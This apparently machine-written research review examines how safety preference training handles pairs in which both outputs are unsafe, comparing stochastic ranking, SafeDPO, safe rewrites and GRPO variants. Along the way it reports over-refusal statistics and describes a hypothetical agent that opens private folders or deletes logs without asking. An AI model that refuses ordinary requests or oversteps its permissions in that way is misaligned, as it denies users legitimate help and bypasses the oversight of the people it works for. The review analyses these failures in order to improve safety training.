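No published work seems to use stochastic ranking in preference training for language models. In the closest uses, the method ranks neural networks that control vehicles or robots. Xin Yao, who helped invent the method, co-wrote both studies described here.

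In *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to assign transport jobs to automated vehicles in a simulated factory. The network had to finish all the jobs quickly while keeping the average delay under a limit. In each generation, the algorithm made 256 copies of the network and added random noise to each copy's weights. Each copy then worked through a set of jobs, and stochastic ranking ordered the copies that had worked on the same set.

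The algorithm then discarded all the copies and moved the original network's weights towards the noise that had ranked well. This is closer to language model training than an ordinary evolutionary search is. Every copy that ranked well influenced the final network, including those that broke the delay limit.

On new sets of jobs, the network trained with stochastic ranking met the limit 97% of the time, compared with 92% when Hu and colleagues used a weighted sum of reward and penalty instead. The two methods performed almost equally under two other ways of choosing the training jobs, at 92% each in one case and 93% against 92% in the other. The team did not test stochastic ranking with P at zero, so it is unclear whether chance contributed anything.

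For their theoretical analysis, they approximated stochastic ranking with a single score:

P × reward − (1 − P) × penalty

Dividing this by P gives a penalty method with a weight of (1 − P)/P, which is 1.22 when P is 0.45. At that weight, the shoplifting outputs rank B, A, S, with the refusal last. In the actual sort, the refusal is the most likely of the three to come first. The results differ because the formula uses the sizes of the scores, while the sort uses only their order. Multiplying every violation by ten would put the refusal first under the formula but would not affect the sort. The analysis is therefore more informative about penalty methods than about ranking by chance.

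An earlier study, *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2023), is less encouraging. It trained simulated robots to move well without exceeding a limit on the average force in their joints. A population of controllers gathered experience, and a separate agent learned from it by reinforcement learning. Stochastic ranking chose which controllers survived.

Stochastic ranking alone was better than ignoring the limit, but it did not do well on four of the five robots. The researchers attribute this to the separate agent still maximising reward, so the constraints affected the data it received but not its goal. Their full method, which also gave the agent an adjustable penalty, kept three of the five robots within the limit. The equivalent mistake with a language model would be to choose the training examples carefully and then reward only helpfulness.

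### The best solution and the whole policy

The bridge argument assumes that the engineer can discard infeasible solutions when the search ends. The final population may contain many of them, but Runarsson and Yao count only feasible solutions when they report the best, median and worst results for a function.

A developer can't do that with a policy. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), for example, sets its safety limit on the average over all the policy's outputs, as Dai and colleagues did. An unsafe output that training used as a bridge still counts toward that average, in proportion to its probability. If 2% of a model's answers to one kind of request are unsafe, a million of those requests will produce about 20,000 unsafe answers, however good the model's best answer is.

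Lowering P to zero late in training might not solve this. Reinforcement learning can directly lower the probability of an unsafe output only when the policy produces it. If an output has a probability of 0.1% and training samples eight outputs for a prompt, the chance that it appears among them is less than 1%. So unsafe behavior that became rare during an early, lenient stage could persist through a strict final stage.

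Language models also have less need for unsafe outputs as bridges between safe ones, since a chat model can nearly always refuse. A model could get stuck on bare refusals, which are safe but not very useful, much as a search gets stuck in a poor feasible region, but it rarely has to produce anything unsafe to get out. Starting from "I can't help with that", the model can add an explanation, then legal alternatives, then an offer to help with the user's underlying problem, and every version is safe.

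Evolutionary algorithms and language models also keep their variety in different ways. In an evolutionary algorithm, an infeasible design has to win comparisons to become a parent, and if it loses, its features may disappear from the population. A language model chooses each word with some randomness, so an unusual output can appear again even after losing a comparison, as long as training has not made it too improbable. Developers who want more exploration can increase this randomness without marking an unsafe output as the winner.

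Runarsson and Yao could calculate every violation exactly, so the only noise in their ranking was what they added, and P controlled the amount. Annotators and cost models already make errors, so adding chance to their judgments may not have the intended effect.

Suppose the helpfulness scores are always right, but the cost model identifies the milder of two outputs only 75% of the time, which is about how often the cost models of Dai and colleagues agreed with annotators. With P at 0.45, B beats A in only 0.55 × 0.75, or 41%, of comparisons. A, the more harmful output, wins most of the time, even though the developer set P below one half to prevent that. B would win a majority only if P were below one third. If the helpfulness scores were also wrong a quarter of the time, B would win 52.5% of comparisons, because some of the helpfulness errors would favor B.

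### Random labels as small margins

In an evolutionary search, each random comparison can change which candidates survive. A reward model learns from the average of many comparisons, so chance produces a small difference in score.

Suppose a developer uses stochastic ranking to label comparisons between A and B, and B wins 55% of them. If d is the score of B minus the score of A, the average loss under the Bradley-Terry model is:

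−0.55 × log σ(d) − 0.45 × log σ(−d)

This is lowest when σ(d) equals 0.55, which gives a gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If P were zero, B would win every comparison and no finite gap would be large enough. The table shows the gap for several values of P. Its last column shows how far DPO would move the policy's odds of B against A from the reference model's odds when β is 0.1.

| P | How often B beats A | Gap in reward | Change in odds under DPO |
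|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | No limit | No limit |
| 0.25 | 75% | 1.10 | × 59,000 |
| 0.45 | 55% | 0.20 | × 7.4 |
| 0.475 | 52.5% | 0.10 | × 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | None |

Such a weak preference is hard to learn. When B wins 55% of the time, learning the correct gap lowers a reward model's average loss only from 0.693 to 0.688. B's lead over A reaches twice its standard error after about 400 comparisons.

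Most datasets label each pair once, so a model can learn the 55% rate only by generalising across similar pairs. If it memorises individual pairs instead, it learns the wrong order for 45% of the pairs on which the two criteria disagree. DPO is particularly prone to this because it trains the policy directly on the pairs.

The original version of stochastic ranking would be worse because it would also randomise mixed pairs. The refusal S would beat the vague shoplifting tip B only 55% of the time. If the reference model were ten times as likely to give the tip as to refuse, DPO with β = 0.1 would still leave the tip 1.3 times as likely as the refusal.

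Random labels also hide how serious a violation is. With P at 0.45, S beats both A and B 55% of the time, although A is much more harmful than B. A reward model trained equally often on all three pairs fits a gap of about 0.13 between S and B and the same gap between B and A. The refusal, S, therefore scores only 0.27 above A, a full guide to shoplifting.

### Randomising only the both-unsafe pairs

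A developer could avoid the worst of this by using chance only when both outputs are unsafe. The refusal, S, would then always beat A and B, so it could score far above both, and B would still lead A by 0.20.

This version has some appeal because it trains the reward model to score B slightly above A without treating B as good, and it gives less weight to severity scores that may be wrong. It also affects only pairs in which the more helpful output is also the more severe violation. An unsafe output that is both milder and more helpful is always preferred.

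But one problem is that the random labels reward helpfulness, which makes sense for the tax answer that contains a slur but not for shoplifting advice. Another is that a small gap in reward doesn't always stay small. Some reinforcement learning methods, including the widely used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), can divide the scores for each prompt by their spread. If the policy produced only A and B in response to a prompt, a gap of 0.20 would then count as much as a gap of 20.

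A developer who wants a small margin can get one without chance. The loss that produces the gap of 0.20 is the same as the loss for a single label with a target of 0.55, like the target of 0.75 that Kazantzidis and colleagues used for some driving clips. On average, the two approaches push the scores in the same direction by the same amount, but the fixed target adds no noise and never marks A as the winner. Unlike a single value of P, the target can also vary from pair to pair, from near 0.5 when two violations are almost equally bad to near 1 when one is much worse.

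### When every attempt breaks a rule

The analogy with evolutionary search is stronger for agents on long tasks. An agent that takes hundreds of steps has many chances to break a rule, so every attempt a developer samples may contain a violation.

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a server. It must not open private folders, and it must ask before deleting anything. In one attempt, it opens a private folder and then gives up. In another, it correctly identifies 50 gigabytes of old logs but deletes them without asking. If the deletion counts as the worse violation, a strict rule ranks the first attempt higher, and training makes the agent more likely to give up. But the second attempt would have been both safe and useful if the agent had asked first. With P at 0.45, the second attempt would rank higher 45% of the time, and the agent would have some reason to keep searching for old logs.

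This is close to what Runarsson and Yao mean by a bridge. The agent could also stop before doing anything, which is equivalent to refusing, but a policy trained to complete tasks may never try that. It is unclear whether such cases are common enough to justify a special rule.

The bridge argument applies most directly when a system searches for one good output and discards the rest. *LCO* (2026) describes such a method for agents. The method treats several outputs of a language model as a population, combines and alters them in words, and has GPT-4o rank the results. If every candidate breaks the safety constraints, the system rejects them all and halts. An unsafe draft can contribute to a better output in such a search without doing lasting harm, because it does not change the model.

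Engineers have good reason to be stricter when the attempts themselves can do damage. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) addresses problems where even testing an unsafe solution should be avoided. Its method always ranks safe solutions above unsafe ones and ranks unsafe ones by the size of their violation, so chance plays no part in the ranking. An agent that practises on a real server can also do damage with its attempts, so unsafe attempts could be used as bridges only in a simulated environment.

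Even in simulation, rewarding the whole second attempt would make both the useful search for old logs and the unapproved deletion more likely. The developer could avoid this by scoring the steps separately, rewarding the agent for finding the logs and penalising it for deleting them without asking. The developer would then not need to pick the winning attempt by chance.

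## Is it better to discard the pair or add a safe output?

The rules so far all determine which of two unsafe outputs should be preferred. A developer can also choose neither, and evolutionary computation has two precedents for this, rejecting infeasible solutions and repairing them.

In evolutionary algorithms, the simplest way to handle a candidate that violates a constraint is to reject it, which Coello Coello's survey calls the death penalty. This requires no violation scores or penalty weight, but if every candidate in the first generation violates a constraint, none remain to produce the next generation.

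Repair turns an infeasible candidate into a feasible one. In the knapsack problem, where the chosen items must stay under a weight limit, a program can repair an overweight selection by removing items until it fits. The engineer then decides whether the repaired version replaces the original in the population. But someone has to write a repair procedure for each kind of problem, and for some problems repair is as hard as the search itself.

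With a both-unsafe pair, rejection means discarding the pair, and repair means rewriting one of the outputs until it is safe.

### Keep, swap or discard

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, built rejection into direct preference optimisation. Their data has one label for which output of a pair is more helpful and a safe-or-unsafe label for each output. Before training, they edit the pairs by three rules:

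- If the more helpful output is safe, keep the pair as it is.
- If the more helpful output is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them, so that the safe one wins.
- If both outputs are unsafe, discard the pair.

In the shoplifting example, the full answer A and the vague answer B are both more helpful than the refusal S, so SafeDPO reverses the preference in both pairs so that S is preferred. It discards the pair of A and B. Nobody has to rank outputs by harm, which makes the data cheaper to collect.

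SafeDPO also adds a margin, Δ, to mixed pairs. If the safe output leads by d points on DPO's score, the loss is −log σ(d − Δ). When d is 5, the loss is 0.007 without a margin and 5.0 with the margin of 10 that Kim and colleagues used in their main experiments. Training therefore keeps widening the lead until it is well over 10 points.

### A reward of minus infinity

The discarding rule comes from a strict goal, which is that the policy should never produce an unsafe output. Kim and colleagues give each safe output its ordinary helpfulness reward, r, and each unsafe output a reward of minus infinity. In the theory behind DPO, the best policy gives an output y this probability:

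π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, the best policy never produces an unsafe output. In a mixed pair, the safe output must always win, which justifies the swap. When both outputs are unsafe, the best policy produces neither, so the researchers conclude that the pair contributes nothing.

That last step is weaker than it looks, because the Bradley-Terry model needs the difference between the two rewards, which is undefined when both are minus infinity. The proof avoids this problem by treating pairs with two unsafe outputs as outside the data it averages over.

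The proof also assumes that, for every prompt, the starting model gives safe outputs a total probability of at least some δ > 0. Otherwise Z could be zero and the formula would fail. Kim and colleagues call this assumption mild because a refusal is always possible. But a possible output may never appear in the training data. If the starting model answers some prompt safely once in a thousand attempts, the assumption holds, but about 998 of every 1,000 pairs sampled for that prompt will be both-unsafe, and SafeDPO would discard them all.

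### What a finite penalty does to the pair

Kim and colleagues reach minus infinity by way of a finite version, in which every unsafe output loses the same fixed penalty, K. They prove that the best policy's total probability of unsafe outputs is at most ε for any K at or above:

(r_max − r_min) + β log((1 − δ)/δ) + β log((1 − ε)/ε)

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10, β is 0.1, the starting model is safe 1% of the time, and the developer will accept unsafe outputs 0.1% of the time. A penalty of 11.2 is enough. If the starting model were safe only once in a million attempts, the penalty would need to be only 12.1. In theory, then, a moderate finite penalty works nearly as well as an infinite one.

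But a finite penalty puts the two unsafe outputs in a definite order. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive a formula for the best policy's odds between any two outputs. For A and B it becomes:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The penalty K cancels because it is subtracted from both outputs' rewards, which leaves only the difference in helpfulness. If A's reward is one point higher and β is 0.1, the best policy's odds of producing A rather than B are 22,000 times the starting model's. So at any finite K, the objective behind SafeDPO would rank the full shoplifting guide above the vague tip.

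A penalty that grew with severity would do the opposite. If each output lost K times its violation score, B would rank above A whenever K was above 1, the critical weight for that pair. As K goes to infinity, both kinds of penalty lead to the same policy with no unsafe outputs, but they rank A and B in opposite orders along the way. A value of minus infinity therefore leaves the order undefined. The order still matters because real training stops short of the ideal policy. For example, human raters judged 5.7% of SafeDPO's answers unsafe.

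Nguyen and colleagues also show that SafeDPO's margin is a finite penalty. With a margin of 10, the method acts as if each unsafe output lost 10 points. If Kim and colleagues had kept the pairs in which both outputs are unsafe, along with their helpfulness labels, the two penalties would have cancelled and the model would have learned to prefer A to B. Discarding the pairs prevents this, which is a better reason to discard them than the argument from an infinite penalty. When the request is harmful and the only available ranking is by helpfulness, discarding the pair is safer than training on that ranking.

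Nguyen and colleagues also discard pairs in which both outputs are unsafe because, they say, ordering outputs of almost zero probability gives "no useful gradient signal". But Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) point out in *Suan* that DPO gives pairs of improbable outputs the same weight as pairs of probable ones. The signal from two unsafe outputs would therefore not be small. It would still change the policy, so the decision to discard the pair has to depend on the direction of that change.

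### What SafeDPO achieved

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and compared SafeDPO with three versions of ordinary DPO. A cost model evaluated the answers. Helpfulness is scaled so that the starting model scores 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness, without a margin, scores 10.

| Method | Treatment of both-unsafe pairs | Harmless, no margin | Harmless, margin of 10 | Helpfulness, margin of 10 |
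|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | More helpful output wins | 38.6% | 51.6% | 9.2 |
| DPO on harmlessness | Milder output wins | 76.8% | 93.9% | 3.4 |
| DPO on pairs with a safe preferred output | Discarded | 50.5% | 62.1% | 8.8 |
| SafeDPO | Discarded | Close to 89% | 97.2% | 4.9 |

The approximate figure for SafeDPO without a margin is the figure for Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues), which Kim and colleagues describe as comparable. Human raters also found the two methods similarly safe, at 94.3% for SafeDPO with its margin and 93.2% for Safe RLHF.

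SafeDPO also refused more harmless prompts than the other methods on XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous. All of its answers to the unsafe prompts were harmless, but it fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts. DPO on harmlessness gave harmless answers to 81.5% of the unsafe prompts and fully or partly refused 4% of the harmless ones. For DPO on pairs with a safe preferred output, the figures were 26.5% and 0.4%. When a user asked how to kill a Python process (a running program), SafeDPO advised contacting an IT professional.

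### Why these comparisons leave the question open

DPO on pairs with a safe preferred output discards both-unsafe pairs, as SafeDPO does. It also drops mixed pairs in which the unsafe output was more helpful, while SafeDPO swaps them. The 35-point gap at the same margin therefore measures the value of swapping, not the effect of discarding both-unsafe pairs.

DPO on harmlessness is a closer comparison because it keeps the both-unsafe pairs and prefers the less harmful output in each. With the same margin, it was 3.4 points less harmless than SafeDPO. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since three SafeDPO runs had an average cost of −6.2 with a standard error of 0.13, while the harmlessness run averaged −5.6. But the two methods also differ on pairs of safe outputs, which DPO on harmlessness ranks by harm and SafeDPO ranks by helpfulness. Training on the safer of two safe outputs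 seems unlikely to make a model less safe, so the both-unsafe pairs are the likelier cause. This is a guess, and the gap is small.

No other experiment in the paper or its appendix changes only the treatment of both-unsafe pairs. Running one would take little compute, since one SafeDPO run took 23 minutes on a machine with 16 GPUs. The dataset already ranks every pair by harm, so the team could have kept the both-unsafe pairs with the less harmful output as the winner. Without the margin, this would be the safe-first rule that Liang and colleagues tested, but they started from different models, so their results can't replace the missing run.

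The cost model classified 25 of SafeDPO's 798 test answers as unsafe, and the starting model had also answered 24 of those 25 prompts unsafely. Discarding the worst prompts' pairs could produce this pattern, but keeping them did not help much, since DPO on harmlessness kept them and still failed on 22 of the same 25 prompts.

### Where over-refusal comes from

SafeDPO's 12.4% over-refusal could come from discarding pairs, from the margin, or from something else in the training. In a wider comparison, Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight base models on PKU-SafeRLHF with several methods, including their own, Suan. The table averages their results over the eight models. The attack column covers four benchmarks of harmful prompts, and the helpfulness column covers three benchmarks scored from 1 to 5.

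| Training | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.0 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.7 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.7 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.2 |

SafeDPO was the safest on average and by far the least helpful. On some models, output quality fell so far that Cherednichenko and Klypa consider the safety scores meaningless. They used a learning rate 200 times that of Kim and colleagues, though they trained small add-on adapters, which usually need a higher rate. Kim and colleagues found that a margin of 50 damaged helpfulness, so a margin of 10 may have been too large in this setting.

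This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding pairs either. Cherednichenko and Klypa used the safety labels to build DPO's pairs, each with a safe output preferred to an unsafe one, so DPO apparently wasn't trained on pairs of unsafe outputs. SafeDPO differed from DPO by including pairs of safe outputs and by using the margin. DPO refused more harmless prompts than SafeDPO, which suggests that pairs of safe outputs help limit over-refusal.

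Suan's result suggests that the loss function matters too. DPO measures the safe output's lead relative to the reference model, so it can keep increasing that lead even when the policy already strongly favours the safe output. Suan weights each pair by the policy's own odds. With its setting of τ = 1, the weight is 0.27 when the two outputs are equally probable and 0.0025 when the safe one is about 150 times as probable. A separate term keeps each output's probability near its starting value. Suan refused far fewer harmless prompts, but gave about three times as many unsafe answers as SafeDPO.

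### A filter that kept 12% of the pairs

Kumar and colleagues discarded much more. They kept only pairs in which GPT-4o-mini judged the preferred output safe and the rejected one unsafe, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs (11.8%) from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF.

Their percentages imply that the filter removed about 43,000 pairs of safe outputs, 38,000 both-unsafe pairs, and 1,000 pairs in which the unsafe output had been preferred to a safe one. SafeDPO's rules would have discarded only the both-unsafe pairs and swapped the preferences in the last group, keeping 59% of the data. Both-unsafe pairs therefore account for less than half of what the filter removed.

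The team then trained three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters each, after other developers had removed their safety training. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to 85% of prompts on three safety benchmarks. Ordinary DPO on the filtered pairs cut this to 23.5%. A curriculum cut it to 9.9% by presenting the pairs from easy to hard in three stages and updating the reference model between stages. After ordinary DPO, the three models' over-refusal rates on XSTest were 0.1%, 0.0% and 1.6%.

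These models trained only on mixed pairs and hardly over-refused, whereas the DPO models of Cherednichenko and Klypa refused a quarter of the harmless prompts. Removing both-unsafe pairs therefore doesn't always cause over-refusal. The starting models may explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues started with finished chat models that had lost their tendency to refuse, while Cherednichenko and Klypa started with base models and gave them brief instruction training.

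Kumar and colleagues did not train on the unfiltered pairs, so the filter's contribution is unknown. They did test training on fewer filtered pairs. On Qwen3-8B, the curriculum reduced harmful answers to 4% with all the filtered pairs, 16% with three-quarters and 46% with half. On LLaMA-3-8B, the figures stayed between 10% and 12%. These were single runs, but they show that a model can depend heavily on how many pairs a filter leaves.

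Filtering also depends on the judge's accuracy. In the team's check, 13 of the 100 outputs that GPT-4o-mini had passed were unsafe. If the same rate held for the training data, about 1,400 of the 10,931 pairs would still be both-unsafe, with the preferred output labelled as safe. Those errors probably fall on borderline violations. A method with a margin would then push the policy hard towards outputs that the filter was meant to exclude.

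### The prompts that lose the most

Discarding pairs in which both outputs are unsafe removes the most data from the prompts that need the most training. If a model answers a prompt unsafely 10% of the time, two independent samples are both unsafe in 1% of cases. This rises to 25% of cases if the model answers unsafely 50% of the time, and to about 90% if it does so 95% of the time, so fewer than one pair in ten would contain a safe output for the model to learn from.

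Sampling more outputs raises the chance of getting a safe one. At a 95% failure rate, eight samples include at least one safe output 34% of the time, and 45 samples do so 90% of the time. The developer can then pair the safe output with each unsafe one. Kumar and colleagues paired safe and unsafe answers this way on BeaverTails, with up to 50 pairs per prompt, and obtained 45,175 mixed pairs from 4,617 prompts.

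However, ordinary DPO produced less safe models when trained on the larger set than on the filtered set. The rate of harmful answers rose from 38% to 59% for Qwen3-8B and from 22% to 72% for LLaMA-3-8B. The trained models also matched only about 62% of held-out labels, against 86% to 89% with the filtered set. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier. Fifty pairs built from one prompt also add less variety than 50 pairs from different prompts.

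When few training prompts cover a type of harm, the model can learn too little about avoiding it. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the filtered training prompts, and the model trained with ordinary DPO still gave harmful answers to 24.2% of the test prompts in that category. Fraud and deception made up 2.5% of the training prompts, and the model gave harmful answers to 36.2% of those test prompts. The rate was 29.7% across all categories with less than 5% of the training prompts and 16.5% across the rest. The team did not report the mix of harms before filtering, so these categories may have been just as rare in the original datasets.

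### Labelling each output separately

A developer can keep both outputs and label each one separately instead of comparing them. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe. It trained a separate helpfulness reward model on pairs. With individual safety labels, A and B are both examples of what to avoid, and neither is ranked above the other.

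Even if the labels don't rank unsafe answers against each other, GRPO can reintroduce a ranking when it normalizes the rewards. Suppose the policy produces four unsafe answers to a prompt, and the reward model gives them a 1%, 1%, 2% and 2% chance of being safe. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so the four rewards become −1, −1, +1 and +1. This ranks two of the unsafe answers above the other two because of tiny differences in a classifier's confidence.

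Rounding each score to safe or unsafe removes this problem, since four identical rewards give no update. But this has the same effect as discarding the whole group, and the policy again learns nothing from the prompt until it happens to produce a safe answer. If the developer subtracts a fixed baseline instead of the group's average, all four answers become less probable, but the update doesn't indicate which answers should replace them.

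Absolute labels are also hardest to assign near the boundary between safe and unsafe. An annotator who can easily say that B is milder than A may be unsure whether B is unsafe at all. If annotators choose "unsafe" when in doubt, the policy learns to avoid harmless answers that resemble B, and over-refusal rises.

### Writing the missing safe output

Adding a safe output gives the model the example that the pair lacks. The best-known method is constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They collected answers from a model trained only to be helpful, using prompts designed to provoke harm. The same model then repeatedly criticised each answer according to a written principle and revised it. They then trained a model to imitate the revisions.

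Bai and colleagues used the revisions as direct examples, but a developer could also use them in comparisons. For the shoplifter, a rewritten answer might decline to help, mention the legal risk and suggest a food bank or a local hardship fund. The developer could then replace the both-unsafe pair with two mixed pairs, one matching the rewritten answer with A and the other matching it with B, without having to rank A against B.

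A stock refusal would also be a safe output, and it would be easier to produce. But if every added output is the same refusal, the model can learn to refuse whenever a prompt looks like the ones in the training data. Rewriting the unsafe output can keep whatever was legitimate in it. For the tax answer that contains a slur, the rewrite would delete the slur and leave the tax advice alone.

This makes repair especially suitable for agents. The agent that found 50 gigabytes of old logs and deleted them without asking made one mistake in an otherwise useful attempt. A rewrite can add a request for permission before the deletion. Discarding the attempt would lose the successful search, and adding a refusal would teach the agent to give up. But the developer has to rerun the repaired attempt in a simulation, because the user might say no, which would change everything after that point.

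The model that repairs unsafe outputs may leave some of the harm in place, so each rewrite needs a safety check, and a lenient judge will pass some that are still unsafe. A rewrite may also be something the policy would almost never generate. DPO can reduce its loss on such a pair by making the unsafe output less likely without making the rewrite likely, so the policy may end up producing some other output. Training directly on the rewrites first, as Bai and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

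### What each choice costs

In the first round of data from Dai and colleagues, both outputs were unsafe in 44% of the pairs. Discarding those would leave 56% of the pairs, while adding a safe output to each would keep them all.

| Choice | Training material | Gap in coverage | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard both-unsafe pairs | 17,648 pairs | Prompts with no safe output | 12.4% on XSTest for SafeDPO with its margin |
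| Keep only mixed pairs | 4,837 pairs | The same prompts, and all comparisons between safe outputs | From 0% to 37% on XSTest, depending on the model and training |
| Label each output | Every output, but no comparisons | No safe example for the worst prompts | Rises if annotators label doubtful outputs unsafe |
| Add a safe rewrite | Up to 45,022 pairs | Prompts whose rewrites fail the safety check | Rises if most rewrites are plain refusals |

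The last figure assumes one rewrite for each of the 13,687 both-unsafe pairs. The real number could be much lower, because Dai and colleagues paired every output for a prompt with every other, so a prompt with six unsafe outputs produced 15 both-unsafe pairs. One good rewrite would provide a safe output to compare with all six, and a prompt that already had a safe output would need no rewrite.

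## When does training make the milder violation more likely?

A reward model will score some unsafe outputs above others even if the developer discards every pair in which both outputs are unsafe. Scoring the vague shoplifting tip (B) above the full guide (A) doesn't necessarily make B more common, because training could lower the probability of both and lower A's faster. Whether this happens depends mostly on what the training method compares each output with.

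### Scoring against the group's average

GRPO samples several outputs for one prompt, typically 4 to 16, and turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an output more probable when its advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. Suppose the reward is −v, where v is the violation score, and the policy produces two full guides and two vague tips. The rewards are −6, −6, −2 and −2, so the mean is −4 and the standard deviation is 2. The guides get an advantage of −1 and the tips get +1, so training makes the model more likely to give vague tips.

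A safe output in the group raises the average, but not always by enough to keep training from making the milder violation more likely. The table also shows the effect of a fixed penalty, a constant that a developer can subtract from the score of every unsafe output, however mild.

| Violations in the group | Fixed charge | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 2, 2 | None | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| 6, 6, 2, 2 | 10 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
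| 0, 2, 2, 6 | None | +1.15, +0.23, +0.23, −1.61 |
| 0, 2, 2, 6 | 10 | +1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1.00 |

In the group with a refusal, the tips still have a positive advantage without a penalty, because one full guide pulls the average reward below theirs. Any penalty above 2 would make their advantage negative. In the group with no refusal, the penalty lowers every reward and the average by the same amount, so it cancels. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), an analysis of three variants of the algorithm, makes the same point about any constant added to all of a group's rewards.

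A very large charge also makes training less sensitive to severity in groups that mix safe and unsafe outputs. At a charge of 100, the advantages in the mixed group are +1.73, −0.55, −0.55 and −0.64, so training pushes the full guide down only slightly more than the tips. The charge accounts for nearly all of the spread in rewards, and dividing by that spread shrinks the differences in severity. GRPO with a large charge is therefore most sensitive to severity in groups with no safe output, where that sensitivity is also most likely to reinforce a violation.

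The same division limits what a developer can achieve by penalising violations more heavily. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained agents on harmless office tasks with a hidden hazard in about one episode in eight. An agent could check for the hazard first, which slightly reduced its reward, or act directly, which usually caused no harm. After ordinary GRPO, agents caused harm in at least 99% of the episodes that contained a hazard, compared with 79% to 92% before training. Multiplying the negative rewards by 4 or 8 left the figure between 94% and 99%. Training still favoured acting directly in groups where nothing went wrong, and no penalty could affect those groups.

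Dong and colleagues propose TAP, which concentrates the update on the worst outputs in each group. It standardises the rewards as GRPO does, gives each output a weight proportional to e^(−2z), where z is the standardised reward, and sets the advantage to 1 minus the group size times the output's share of the weight. Harm fell to between 57% and 82%, below the untrained level for all three models. But TAP would be a poor choice for graded violations, because it can reinforce small violations almost as strongly as safe behaviour. In the group with violations of 0, 2, 2 and 6, it gives the refusal an advantage of +0.98 and the tips +0.90, because nearly all of the weight goes to the full guide. Even with a fixed penalty of 10 for any violation, the tips would get +0.31.

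### Groups in which every output fails

If the reward records only whether an output is safe, a group of unsafe outputs has identical rewards and every advantage is zero. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, found that half of the groups were like this when they trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with eight outputs per group. If p is the chance that an output is safe and G is the group size, the chance of a group with both kinds is:

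1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight outputs and p at 1%, this probability is about 8%, so the other 92% of groups provide no training signal about safety. A group of eight refusals also has zero advantages, so the two cases have the same effect on the update.

Graded scores restore a training signal, but that signal can make a failed output more likely. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) documented this in models trained to judge answers to maths and coding problems. In one group of outputs, a wrong judgment received a reward of −1, but the group's average reward was −1.125, so the wrong judgment had an advantage of +0.125. In a batch from early in training, 18% of all outputs were failures with a positive advantage.

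Their remedy is to stop the baseline from falling below the pass mark. The advantage becomes:

reward − max(pass mark, group mean)

With rewards of −6, −6, −2 and −2 and a pass mark of zero, the baseline is 0 instead of −4, so the advantages equal the rewards. Training then makes every violation less likely and pushes against the severe ones three times as strongly, which preserves the ranking without rewarding anything unsafe. If the reward also includes helpfulness, a fixed penalty for violations can keep even a very helpful violation below the pass mark. The penalty no longer cancels out, because the baseline no longer moves with it.

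Garg and colleagues did not test this on safety, and their results are modest. When they trained on coding problems, their method averaged 65.5% accuracy on coding, against 67.1% for GRPO, and 61.7% on maths, against 60.2% for GRPO. It also improved more slowly on hard coding problems, scoring 75.6% against GRPO's 87.0% halfway through training, although the gap had almost closed by the end. For safety, the guarantee about the sign of the advantage probably matters more than a point or two of accuracy.

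Lowering the probability of every unsafe output doesn't determine which outputs replace them. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) measured how the probability of right answers changed on maths questions for which the model had produced both right and wrong answers. After a single GRPO update on each question, the right answers barely gained probability in some cases and lost it in others, apparently because lowering the probability of wrong answers also lowered that of right answers that shared wording with them. A refusal shares less wording with a shoplifting guide, but a careful, partly helpful answer may share a lot.

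Some remedies from mathematics would be risky here. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of groups of 16 answers contained no right answer early in training, and 35% still had none at the end. Its method penalises a wrong answer more if the model was confident in it, which raised accuracy on a standard maths test from 54.1% to 56.6% for one model and from 67.1% to 68.6% for another. The method then subtracts the group's average, so the wrong answers that the model was least confident in get a positive advantage. This does little harm in mathematics, because wrong answers are usually equally useless and an unusual attempt may lead to a right one. But if a model usually answers an unsafe request with a vague tip and only occasionally with a full guide, the same rule would reinforce the full guide.

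Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with three methods that other researchers had designed for groups without a signal. On Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, the average error over three tests of harmful answers and one of over-refusal was 15.5% with GRPO and between 16.1% and 16.5% with the other three methods. Chen and colleagues recommend that training also raise the probability of a written safe response to each harmful prompt, whatever the group contains. Their full method reduced the error to 1.9%, and removing only the safe responses raised it to 4.7%.

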